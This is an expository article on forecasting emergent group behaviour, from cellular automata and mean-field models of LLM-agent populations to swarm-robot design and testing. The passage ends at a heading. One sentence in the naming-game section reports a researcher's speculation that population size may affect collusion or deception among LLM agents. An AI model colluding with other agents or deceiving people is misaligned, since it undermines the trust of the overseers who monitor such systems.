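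In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the 20 agents could talk to one another. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance fluctuated slightly above the threshold.

Accurate forecasts are still possible in the El Farol problem. A secret forecast can be right because nobody reacts to it. A public forecast can also be right if attendance falls gradually as the forecast rises. Suppose people differ in how much crowding they tolerate, so that attendance falls by two for every three people added to the forecast. A forecast of f then brings 100 − 2f/3 people, and a forecast of 60 brings exactly 60. To find that number, the forecaster has to know how people will react.

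### What a coarser description can predict

Forecasts often fail because they include details that nobody needs. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested on cellular automata how much becomes predictable when an observer gives up some of the detail. Their method, called coarse-graining, has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a way of summarising each block as a single coarse cell. Some different blocks must get the same summary, so this loses information.
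3. Look for a rule for the coarse cells in which one step always matches N steps of the original rule.

If f is the original rule, P the summary and g the coarse rule, the requirement is that

P(fᴺ(a)) = g(P(a))

for every starting row a. An observer who wants only the summary can then forget the original cells and run g.

Rule 146 is a good example because its rows look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. We can replace each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which is 1 only if the block is solid (111). Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. Those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So a block is solid after three steps only if it and the blocks on either side were all solid at the start.

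Under the coarse rule, therefore, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest rules. If ten solid blocks lie in a row, with blocks that are not solid at both ends, eight will be left after three steps, six after six steps, and none after 15. An observer can predict this exactly without knowing anything about the random-looking cells around the solid blocks.

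There are 256 rules for updating a row of cells in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of them, but not for Rule 30 and 15 others. They suspected that more computing power would let them coarse-grain those too, because the number of possible summaries grows so fast with block size. For summaries that turn each block into a 0 or a 1, there are 65,534 to try with blocks of four cells and about 4.3 billion with blocks of five.

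The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the simplifications are slight. With blocks of six cells, for example, one coarse version of Rule 110 has 63 states instead of 64. Another coarse version is completely predictable but useless, because every coarse cell is 0 after the first step. It sets a coarse cell to 1 only for the sequence 01010, which can never appear after that step. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call this trivial.

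Israeli and Goldenfeld found a better example in a 14-state automaton that Albert and Culik designed to imitate all other cellular automata. Its design leaves some entries in the rule table open. When they filled these with an instruction to leave the cell unchanged, they found a coarse four-state version in which no cell ever changes. This version represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else.

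A universal rule can have such a predictable description because the undecidable questions concern details that the description leaves out. Whether a computation ever stops may depend on a single moving signal, and an observer who records only the lasting structures misses that signal.

Not every summary can be predicted. *More Really is Different* (2008) constructs systems whose large-scale properties are undecidable. For example, if a program fills the whole grid with living cells when it stops, then predicting even the average number of living cells requires predicting whether the program stops.

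There is also no general method for finding a useful summary. Physicists can calculate how strongly they must heat a fluid from below before it forms regular columns. But Rupe and Crutchfield write in *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (2023) that no general theory predicts which patterns will appear in systems driven far past such thresholds, and they cite hurricanes as a case existing theory can't explain.

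### What a designer can hope to say

The most useful forecast is often an average that doesn't depend on how the system starts. Rule 184 is a toy model of traffic in which a car moves forward one place whenever the place ahead is empty. On a circular road with 100 places and 30 cars, the cars eventually spread out and all 30 move at every step. With 70 cars, only 30 can move at each step, because there are only 30 gaps. These long-run counts don't depend on where the cars start, but the positions of the jams do.

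When history matters more, a designer may have to predict a range instead of a single outcome, and wait before doing so. In an urn with 80 red balls and 20 blue ones, the final share of red will very probably be between 72% and 88%. At the start, an equally reliable range would have covered nearly everything from 0% to 100%.

If a system has several possible stable states, the designer can try to list them all and make sure that each is acceptable. For example, it doesn't matter which person rings back after a dropped call, so the designer doesn't have to predict which convention people will settle on. If one of the possible states is a street full of litter, the designer has to make that state impossible or intervene early.

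All such statements depend on how the agents respond to one another. Arthur noted that if everyone's forecasting method always predicted attendance below 60, all 100 people would come to the bar every week. A designer who expected an average of 60 without checking how people make their forecasts would then be off by 40.

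## Can one agent's measured behaviour predict the group's?

To forecast what a group will do, a designer has to know how its members respond to one another. That is hard to measure in people, because researchers can seldom control the situations people face outside small experiments. Language-model agents are much easier to study. A researcher can describe a situation in a prompt, ask the model 200 times what it would do, then change one detail and ask again. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, add that a model given the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population, whereas people may act differently in a laboratory.

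If a designer could calculate what 10,000 agents will do from one agent's answers, they would not have to run all 10,000. Physicists have long used a method called mean-field theory for calculations of this kind.

### Replacing partners with an average

In a real population, each agent meets particular partners in a particular order. Mean-field theory leaves this out and treats every partner as a random member of the population. The calculation then only has to track the share of agents in each state.

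Suppose that agents choose between the words M and Q, and that each remembers only the last word it heard. Tests on a single agent show that it says M 90% of the time if it last heard M, and 20% of the time if it last heard Q. Let x be the share of agents that last heard M. A random partner then says M with probability 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x). If each agent has one meeting per unit of time on average, x changes at the rate

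dx/dt = −x + 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 − 0.3x.

The −x term is there because each meeting erases an agent's old memory, and the next two terms give the share of agents that remember M afterwards. The rate is zero when x is 2/3, and x rises towards that value from below and falls towards it from above. So two numbers measured on one agent are enough to predict that M's share will settle at two-thirds, wherever it starts.

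Agents that remember more have more possible states, and each state k has its own equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i ends up in state k after meeting an agent in state j. The double sum adds up all the kinds of meeting that lead to state k, each weighted by how often it happens.

### Preferences that appear only in groups

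In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) applied this equation to the naming game. Three of the four researchers had run the earlier experiment in which populations of language models agreed on a letter. This time the agents chose between two words, and each remembered its own and its partner's choices from its last five interactions.

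That allows 1,365 different memories, including the empty one that every agent starts with. The researchers described each memory to a model in a prompt and recorded the probability it gave each word. They could then simulate agents using these probabilities, without querying the model again.

Flint and colleagues checked this shortcut in a 2025 preprint. For one model and 64 different memories, they compared the table with 1,000 live answers per memory. They found a statistically significant difference for four memories, and chance alone would produce about three. In three cases where they ran live populations, those populations also chose each word about as often as the simulated ones did.

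Flint and colleagues compared the word an agent preferred before it interacted with others to the word that populations of 24 agents settled on. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B), all now more than a year old, on eleven pairs of words associated with social stereotypes, such as "her" and "his". They call it collective bias when interaction makes a population more likely to settle on one of two equally good options.

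Interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. In GPT-4o and Llama populations, it amplified an initial preference for "Mexican" over "American", created a preference for "African" over "White" where agents had started out neutral, and reversed an initial preference for "straight" over "gay". An agent's first choice can therefore reveal little about what its group will favour. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet populations of QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his". The words were only labels in a matching game, so these results are not good evidence of how the models would treat people.

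As in the experiment with letters, testing agents only before their first interaction would miss such preferences. That test measures only the entry for an empty memory, one of 1,365 in the table, which no longer matters after the first meeting.

### Why size matters

Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o populations that had to choose between "White" and "African" settled on "African" this often:

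| Number of agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Mean-field theory explains this pattern. In many cases, agreement on either word is stable, and the word a population settles on depends on which side of a dividing line it starts. As a simplified example, suppose a population ends up with M if at least 45% of agents say M in the first round, and each agent's first choice is a coin toss. The share saying M will fall below 45% in 38% of runs with 10 agents, about 14% with 100, and less than 0.1% with 1,000. A large population will therefore almost certainly end up with M, although no agent preferred M at the start.

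Above a certain size, populations that reached agreement always chose the same word. This threshold ranged from 2 agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Size could also reverse the bias. A single Llama agent preferred "straight", and only populations of six or more favoured "gay".

This can easily mislead a designer who runs a small trial. Ten trials with ten GPT-4o agents each would probably end with about seven groups choosing "African" and three choosing "White". That looks like a mild preference, but a group of 1,000 agents would be certain to choose "African". In a City St George's news release, Ariel Flint suggested that current tests may be missing risks that arise only at particular population sizes "because nobody thought to vary the number". Flint also sees no reason to think that group size wouldn't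 affect collusion or deception, though the study did not test either.

The equation also predicts which populations will never agree. It shows whether the number of dissenters will shrink or grow when all but a few agents use the same word. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", it predicts that dissent will grow whichever word the majority starts with, and large Llama populations did stay mixed.

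Size can have the opposite effect when agents see more of the group. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied agents that could see the whole group's choices. These agents tended to follow the majority, but less strongly as the group grew, and above a critical size they could no longer agree. ScienceAlert reports a limit of around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and roughly 80 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

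The two results are compatible because the agents saw different information. An agent that remembers only five meetings gets the same kind of prompt in a population of ten as in one of 10,000, so one table of its responses is enough for every population size. An agent that sees the whole group gets a different prompt when the group grows, so a researcher has to measure its responses again.

### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

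Agents on a social network also see different things, because some have many more contacts than others. Baumann and Starnini studied how this affects information cascades, in which a post spreads because people see others sharing it.

They placed 1,000 agents on a network and had a few, chosen at random, share a political post. Every other agent learned how many of its contacts had shared the post and decided whether to share it too. Agents that declined decided again each time another contact shared, and agents that shared could not undo it. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers. All the agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, with a prompt describing a social media user who tries to maximise engagement.

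The researchers then tested a single agent in isolation to estimate f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They collected 200 answers for each combination of m and k.

An agent with 10 contacts, 2 of whom had shared a post, shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent with 100 contacts, 20 of whom had shared, did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction was 20% in both cases, so the fraction alone didn't determine how likely an agent was to share. The number of sharers alone didn't determine it either, since agents with more contacts needed a larger number, though a smaller fraction, before they were more likely than not to share.

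A post's content mattered most to agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent shared it 82% of the time. In the same situation, it shared each of the other three posts, about migration and the police, at most 23% of the time.

### Predicting where a cascade tips

A small change in the number of initial sharers can make an enormous difference to a cascade. Suppose that every agent has five contacts and shares a post as soon as two of them have. Let s be the share of agents that post it at the start, and q the probability that any given contact eventually shares it. A contact that isn't an initial sharer has four other contacts, and shares if at least two of those do. Mean-field theory treats each of them as sharing with the same probability q, which gives

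q = s + (1 − s)(6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴).

The second bracket is the probability that at least two of the four share. To solve the equation, one starts with q = 0, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new q, and repeats until q stops changing. If 5% of agents share the post at the start, q settles just below 10%, and the cascade reaches about 12% of the population. If 6% share it at the start, q keeps rising until practically everyone has shared the post. The tipping point is about 5.1%.

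Baumann and Starnini used an equation of this kind with their measured probabilities in place of the two-contact rule, averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts. They also had to allow for agents getting several chances. An agent that would share with a probability of 10% at its first chance, 20% at its second and 30% at its third declines all three with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. So it ends up sharing half the time, although it was never more than 30% likely to share at any one moment. In general, the probability that an agent has shared by the time m contacts have is

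F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

The table shows the percentage of agents that must initially share a post for it to reach half of all agents, according to this calculation. The first two networks are random, with averages of two and five contacts per agent. In the third, most agents have three to five contacts, but a few hubs have dozens.

| Post | Two contacts | Five contacts | With hubs |
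|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

The gun post needs very few initial sharers on the first network because agents there often see only one contact share it, and one is usually enough for them to share this post too.

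The predictions were close to the results when the researchers ran whole populations with a live model making every decision. On the network with five contacts, between 5.9% and 20.6% of agents had to share a post initially for it to reach half of the population, depending on which of the four posts it was. The predicted range was 5.8% to 21.1%. On the network with hubs, the range was 5.6% to 14.7%, about a percentage point higher than predicted. The largest discrepancy was for the post about the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

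### What goes wrong with a single curve

Earlier predictions for language-model agents mostly gave every agent the same response. To see how much this simplification worsens predictions, Baumann and Starnini averaged their measurements into one curve that depended only on the fraction of contacts who had shared, giving each number of contacts equal weight.

On the network with hubs, this curve put the tipping point at 1% or less for every post, when it should have been between 4% and 13%. A designer using the curve would expect a post shared by 2% of agents at the start to spread widely, but it would stay small. The average is misleading because agents in this network have 147 different numbers of contacts, most of them large. Agents with ten or more contacts make up 11% of the population but account for 94% of the average, so the curve mostly describes hubs.

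The curve can also underestimate sharing. It gives an agent a 45% chance of sharing the gun post when one of three contacts has shared it, but the actual chance is 82%. It therefore fails to predict a cascade on the network with two contacts per agent, where sharing spreads from 1.6% of the population to about 73%.

A more sensible average weights each number of contacts by how often a cascade reaches agents with that many. Across the twelve combinations of post and network, it reduces the average error in the predicted final size of the cascade from 14 to about 8 percentage points, but the error is still at least 4 points in every combination.

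Measuring the response in one large group gives worse predictions. Suppose researchers test agents with 155 contacts, then use the results to predict how an agent responds when one of its three contacts shares a post. If they assume the response depends on the fraction of contacts who share, they treat the agent as if about 52 of 155 had shared, and they predict that every post spreads throughout every network. If they assume it depends on the number, they treat the agent as if one of 155 had shared, and they predict that nothing spreads.

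The full measurement succeeds largely because these agents are so simple. Each decision depends only on the post and two numbers, so a table of those numbers describes an agent completely. Baumann and Starnini say they expected the agreement. The single curve's failures are more informative because they occurred even with such simple agents. An evaluation that leaves out something the agent will see in use can give the wrong forecast, no matter how many times researchers repeat the question.

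Measuring responses for up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. Once these responses are measured, the calculation covers any similar network with up to 155 contacts per agent without further queries.

### Partners who keep meeting

Even a perfect description of one agent cannot reliably predict the group's behaviour if mean-field theory is wrong about whom the agent meets. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the response tables from the two-word naming game to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The tables remain valid because agents in this game never learn how many contacts they have, but each agent now keeps meeting the same few partners.

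In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. In the other two, both with GPT-4o, the winner depended on the network. When any agent could meet any other, populations of 10,000 or more always settled on "she" over "he". When each agent had just four contacts, "he" won 95% of runs with 10,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. A forecast based on the fully mixed case was therefore wrong more often for the larger population.

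Networks also let some populations agree that could not agree without them. Large Llama populations choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when everyone could meet, but always did when each agent had only four contacts. When Passaro and colleagues gave the agents new contacts before every interaction, keeping the number of contacts the same, the populations never agreed. Partners who meet repeatedly become more alike, and mean-field theory leaves this out because it treats each partner as a random member of the population.

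The network matters for security too. In the network with the largest hubs, a committed minority that always used the other word typically needed 3% of the population to overturn a convention if its members were the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random, and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. A test in which all agents can meet can't reveal this difference, because no position is better than any other.

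Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, proposes a rule for when averages are reliable. If all the agents respond to one figure for the whole population, such as the inflation rate, random differences between them cancel out. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, so a population 100 times larger has an error a tenth the size. If agents respond to their neighbours, the error eventually stops shrinking as the population grows, and may increase.

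Averages can also fail to predict the group's behaviour when agents misread a shared figure. Suppose inflation is 4%, but half the agents believe it is 2% and the other half 6%. If agents cut their spending only when they think inflation is above 5%, half of them will cut it, although an agent with the average belief of 4% would not.

Itkin tested the rule on eight published simulations, replacing each language-model agent with a simple formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's decisions. The error changed with population size as predicted, except in two cases, which Itkin traced to sharply curved responses like the one in the inflation example. One simulation was an economy known for reproducing Okun's law, the link between unemployment and output. Itkin found that agents following a rule with no economic behaviour also reproduced the law, so reproducing it is no evidence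 that a model of the agents is right.

### More complicated agents

The agents in these studies are much simpler than most that companies deploy. Baumann and Starnini used one small model, one prompt and four posts, and their agents had no memory. In the naming game, every agent in a population ran on the same model, remembered five interactions and chose between two words.

Measuring every situation soon becomes impossible as agents get more complicated. Doubling the memory to ten interactions raises the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. With a memory of five interactions but ten options, as in the original experiment with letters, an agent has about 10 billion possible memories. A population that mixes models or personalities needs a separate table for each kind of agent. When agents write to each other in ordinary language, nobody can list all the messages they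 might receive.

Flint and colleagues tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Interaction still created preferences that grew stronger with population size, but the researchers could test only a limited range of sizes and don't yet know whether reversals also occur.

None of these agents had much reason to plan ahead either. Partners in the naming game win or lose together, so they gain nothing by misleading one another. Rival firms, by contrast, may change their strategies as they learn how others behave, so a response measured today could be out of date next month.

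Baumann and Starnini suggest adding detail in steps, first with one response for each personality and then with responses that depend on an agent's history. At each step, researchers would compare the forecast with a full simulation, stopping when the two agreed. This would show how much a designer needs to measure about each agent, but it would require the full simulations that the method was meant to avoid.

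El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied several of these complications at once. They ran about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, that discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. Each agent had its own personality or expertise and sent messages giving its opinion and a reason. Some of its contacts were labelled friendly and others unfriendly.

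The forecast ignores what the messages say. It gives the probability that an agent will agree with a statement in the next round as

P(agree) = σ(g + aF + bU),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and g is the agent's own leaning on the question. F is the number of friendly contacts who agree minus the number who disagree, and U is the same for unfriendly contacts. The weights a and b measure how strongly each kind of contact influences the agent.

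Given only the starting opinions, this formula predicted later opinions with 61% to 77% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. A mean-field version, in which every agent responds to the group's average opinion, scored 55% to 68%. Knowing which agents were connected improved predictions a lot for GPT-4o mini on political statements, but hardly at all for some other models on mathematics. In groups of 64 agents that combined two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the formula was 70% accurate on political statements and 67% accurate on mathematics.

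These forecasts are less accurate than those for the simpler agents. El and colleagues estimated the leanings and weights by watching groups interact, not by testing one agent alone, and then applied them to new questions and networks. A designer would therefore still have to run some groups first.

Part of the remaining error may be unavoidable. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same agents, question and network, and the outcomes often differed. The initial majority might survive in one run and be overturned in another, for instance. The formula was better at predicting how often each type of outcome would occur, with an average error of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for political statements. A designer could use it to estimate what share of groups will abandon their initial majority, but not to identify which groups will.

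## How do engineers design and test when no proof exists?

Most systems are too complicated for the compilers that guarantee a result or for forecasts based on one agent's responses, so their designers have to build a version, run it and change it when it goes wrong. They learn much more if they treat each run as an experiment and write down a prediction beforehand.

### Design as a series of experiments

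Edmonds and Bryson argued in *The Insufficiency of Formal Design Methods* (2004) that the intended behaviour of a complex system is only a hypothesis about what the system will do. The hypothesis is a sensible starting point, but it is probably wrong.

Part of their case is a proof, based on Turing's result about whether programs stop, that no program can turn every formal specification into software that meets it. They also prove that no program can check in every case whether software meets its specification. These limits apply even to very simple agents. In their example, each agent holds some tokens, gives tokens to others and picks its next plan by checking whether a particular agent has run out. Groups of such agents can carry out any computation.

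As with the Game of Life, this rules out only a universal method. Edmonds and Bryson's other argument is probably more important in practice. Software can meet its specification perfectly and still fail, because the specification was wrong or has gone out of date. A spam filter, for example, changes the kind of spam people send.

They therefore want programmers to publish code together with testable hypotheses about its behaviour. For each hypothesis, a public record would give the range of conditions tested, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. One entry might be Rangoni and Jager's finding that four cleaners can keep a street clean if it starts clean. An engineer planning for 300 pedestrians would see that the tests covered only 100, and could test with 300 and add the results.

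Fromm also thinks that the scientific method is the general way to engineer emergence, and describes it as a cycle:

1. Define what the system is for.
2. Gather information and look at existing solutions.
3. Work down from the wanted outcome to a model of the agents, and identify its parameters.
4. Plan an experiment and predict the result.
5. Run the experiment and collect data.
6. Analyse the data.
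7. Draw conclusions and return to step 3.

One of Fromm's examples is a cellular automaton in which a pattern copies itself. John von Neumann designed one mostly by reasoning, with 29 possible states for each cell. Edgar Codd later designed one with eight. Codd chose some simple behaviours to combine later, wrote part of the rule, ran it on a computer and backtracked whenever it had unwanted consequences. The reduction in states may not be due entirely to the computer, since Codd could also learn from von Neumann's design.

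The cycle includes no method for coming up with a good model in step 3, and it may never produce one. Fromm compares it to the "graduate student algorithm", a joke among computer scientists about locking a student in a room with a computer until the student solves the problem.

### Agents that repair their own cooperation

A design methodology can make step 3 easier by suggesting what kind of rules to try. In 2002, Carole Bernon, Marie-Pierre Gleizes and colleagues presented one called ADELFE, whose French name means roughly "workshop for developing software with emergent functionality".

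With ADELFE, the designer doesn't program the collective outcome. Each agent gets a normal job and a second set of rules for noticing when it is not cooperating well and doing something about it. Noël and Zambonelli (2015), in *Methodological Guidelines for Engineering Self-organization and Emergence*, note that the theory behind this approach calls the two parts nominal and cooperative behaviour. Cooperation can break down at three points:

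- **Perception:** the agent receives a signal that it can't understand, or that could mean several things.
- **Decision:** it understands the signal but can't draw any useful conclusion from it.
- **Action:** what it is about to do would help nobody, duplicate another agent's work or get in another agent's way.

Noël and Zambonelli describe a task that suits this kind of design. Robots search an unknown environment for victims, and several robots must reach each victim to secure them. The robots can communicate only over a limited distance.

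Suppose each victim needs three robots, and each robot normally goes to the nearest victim it knows of. Four robots gather around one victim and two around another. The fourth robot at the first victim detects that it isn't needed, so its repair rule sends it to the second victim, where the other robots have signaled for help. Both victims now have three robots, although no robot planned the division.

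Suppose there are only four robots, with two at each victim. All four wait for a third robot that never comes. The designer could add a rule that a robot leaves for the other victim after waiting for a minute. But if all four leave at once, they swap places and wait again, much like the commuters who kept switching roads together. If each robot instead leaves with a probability of one half, there is a 10 in 16 chance that at least three end up at the same victim. A designer who looked only at one robot's rules could easily miss this problem, but a simulation would probably reveal it within minutes.

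The theory behind ADELFE includes a theorem that for any system that does its job properly, there is a system of cooperative agents that does the same job. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find those agents, or to check whether the designers have thought of every way that cooperation can fail.

Fromm wrote that nobody had yet shown that ADELFE can produce interesting new forms of emergent behaviour. In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*, Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021) still criticised ADELFE and similar methodologies for not explaining how local behaviour leads to the behaviour of the system. ADELFE is therefore best seen as a source of promising hypotheses that designers have to test.

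### Letting a computer search for the rules

Another way to find local rules is to let a computer try a great many of them and keep those that produce the best collective outcome. EvoStick, a simple method of this kind for robot swarms, works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a score, such as the number of robots standing on a black patch after two minutes.
2. The computer generates 100 random controllers. Each is a small neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds.
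3. It gives every robot in a simulated swarm a copy of the same controller, runs the swarm and records the score. It does this for each controller.
4. It keeps the best 20 controllers and replaces the rest with randomly altered copies of those 20.
5. It repeats the last two steps until it has used up its computing budget.

Nobody has to work out what a single robot should do. But a controller that works well in simulation may work badly on real robots. Roboticists call this the reality gap.

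In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) measured this gap with 20 small wheeled robots on five missions, including gathering in a shelter and making round trips between a food source and a nest. They compared EvoStick with eight more sophisticated methods of evolving neural networks. Each method designed ten controllers per mission, using up to 200,000 simulated runs for each controller.

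They also tested two methods for comparison. In one, the robots moved at random. The other, called Chocolate, searches a much smaller set of possible controllers. It can combine only six ready-made behaviours, such as stopping or moving towards neighbours, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor.

In simulation, all nine evolutionary methods clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On real robots, the evolutionary methods were only marginally better than the random walk. Chocolate's scores fell much less than theirs, and it beat all nine.

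Some of the causes were physical. Simulated robots slid along walls and past one another, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Real robots also differ slightly in their sensors and motors, so swarms that circled neatly in simulation lost their formation.

But the random walk scored about the same in simulation as in reality, so the simulator was reasonably accurate. The evolved controllers had apparently adapted too closely to the simulator's details.

 

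When *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* appeared in 2015, few studies had used real swarms, and most of those used small wheeled robots. The gap between simulation and reality could be much larger or smaller for boats or drones.

Chocolate does better because it has fewer ways to exploit a simulator's quirks. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) introduced this approach with an earlier version called Vanilla. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) found that Vanilla beat EvoStick on five new tasks but did not beat human designers. The team then gave Vanilla a better search algorithm and renamed it Chocolate, which did outperform the human designers. However, Chocolate can't produce a behaviour that its ready-made parts can't express. If a mission requires robots to signal to each other, for example, someone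 has to write a new part first.

### Testing in a different simulator

Engineers would save a lot of work if they could predict which controllers will work well on real robots. Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, collected 1,021 controllers that earlier studies had tested on real robots. They compared the controllers in pairs to see whether results from the simulator used to design them predicted which would do better in reality. The predictions were correct only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

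A second simulation model with different settings correctly identified the better of two controllers 54% of the time, which is still poor. When the controllers came from different kinds of design method, such as an evolved network and one designed by a person, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 51% for the original simulator. It also reduced the typical error in the predicted scores of evolved networks from about 500% of the real score to about 100%.

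The second model was a better test mainly because the controllers had not had a chance to adapt to it, rather than because it was more realistic. When Ligot and Birattari used the second model for design, EvoStick's controllers lost 86% of their simulated performance on real robots, compared with 81% when they were designed in the original model. Chocolate's controllers lost 25% with the second model and 29% with the original. Neither difference is large enough to mean much. Engineers should therefore keep at least one simulator out of the design process.

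The gap between simulation and reality doesn't always lower performance. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), a built-in safety system made real robots slow down or turn away from one another earlier than simulated ones, which helped them in a mission that required a controlled speed. Engineers can also change the robots to match the simulation more closely. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) reports that better distance sensors and other hardware improvements made swarm controllers much more reliable.

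### Tuning rules to hit a target

Automatic search can produce a controller that nobody understands. In *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures* (April 2026), Slezak and Hagh proposed a more transparent procedure. They tested it on simulated builders inspired by tent caterpillars, which spin silk nests between branches. Each builder sees only a limited distance, remembers nothing and lays straight threads between two branches that form a V.

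The designer first lets the builders act at random to see which results occur by chance. If the target is out of reach or the results vary too much, the designer changes the rules. The expected progress per step is the probability that a step helps times the average gain when it does, so a better rule has to raise at least one of the two. Finally, the designer adjusts parameters, such as how far builders can see, until the average result matches the target.

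One target was for the threads to cover 80% of the available area after 200 steps. Random builders couldn't do this, because more and more of their threads crossed areas they had already covered. Slezak and Hagh tried two other rules. Under the first, a builder always ran its thread to the farthest point it could see, which made each thread longer. Under the second, it built only if the area around it still had gaps, and chose the thread that would fill the most. They took the required viewing distance from earlier results and ran 100 new simulations for each rule. Coverage averaged 79.9% with the first rule and 80.7% with the second.

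These averages are very close to the target, but individual structures could be far from it. Slezak and Hagh allowed a standard deviation of up to 25 percentage points. A rule that covered everything in half the runs and only 60% in the other half would have stayed within that limit. With so much variation, the average of 100 runs could easily be off by two or three points, so hitting the target within one point would be partly luck.

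They had better control over the density of the threads. The target was 7 lines per unit area, and three versions of the rule produced averages of 6.7, 6.7 and 7.1. The standard deviation was at most 0.5, so a typical structure was also close to the target. The simulated builders don't coordinate with each other, and nobody has yet tried the rules on physical builders.

### How many runs are enough?

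A hundred simulations usually give a decent estimate of a system's average behavior but reveal little about rare failures. Engineers who need to rule out failures completely can sometimes use model checking, in which a program examines everything a system could do. Luo and colleagues give the example of two trains approaching a single-track tunnel from opposite ends. The trains tell each other how urgent their journeys are, and the one with the more urgent journey goes first. This system has so few possible states that a program can check them all and confirm that the trains never crash.

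For larger systems, the time required can grow exponentially. Twenty robots with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ combinations of states. Statistical model checking examines a random sample of runs instead:

1. The engineer states a requirement that a program can check, such as "the robots secure every victim within 30 minutes".
2. The engineer specifies the conditions that may occur and how likely each one is, including different floor plans, noisy sensors and broken robots.
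3. The computer draws new conditions at random for each run and records whether the system met the requirement.
4. The engineer calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose that 3,000 runs produce no failures. To find the highest plausible failure rate, the engineer solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

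which gives p ≈ 0.001. If the failure rate were 0.1% or higher, a perfect record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%.

After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 such runs, the rate could still be as high as 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If one of 3,000 runs fails, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

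So many runs are seldom practical with real robots. At two minutes each, 3,000 runs would take 100 hours, plus time to charge batteries and reposition the robots. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) cites the difficulty of large physical experiments as a reason for testing its swarm controllers in simulation, with 100 trials per condition.

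The calculation can mislead when an engineer tests several designs and picks the best. Suppose 20 designs each have a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 runs without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If the engineer picks a design because it had no failures, those runs don't justify 95% confidence in it, and it needs a fresh set of runs. A design also needs fresh runs after the engineer fixes a fault, because repeating the old ones would show only that it can handle conditions the engineer has already seen.

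The runs also have to be independent. An engineer who uses only ten floor plans for all 3,000 runs learns a lot about those ten buildings but much less about others.

Above all, the limit applies only to the conditions in the simulation. Suppose 2% of real buildings are full of smoke, the simulation contains none, and the robots fail in half of the smoky buildings. The real failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the calculated limit. More runs of the same simulation would lower the limit without making the robots safer.

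### Watching the system after release

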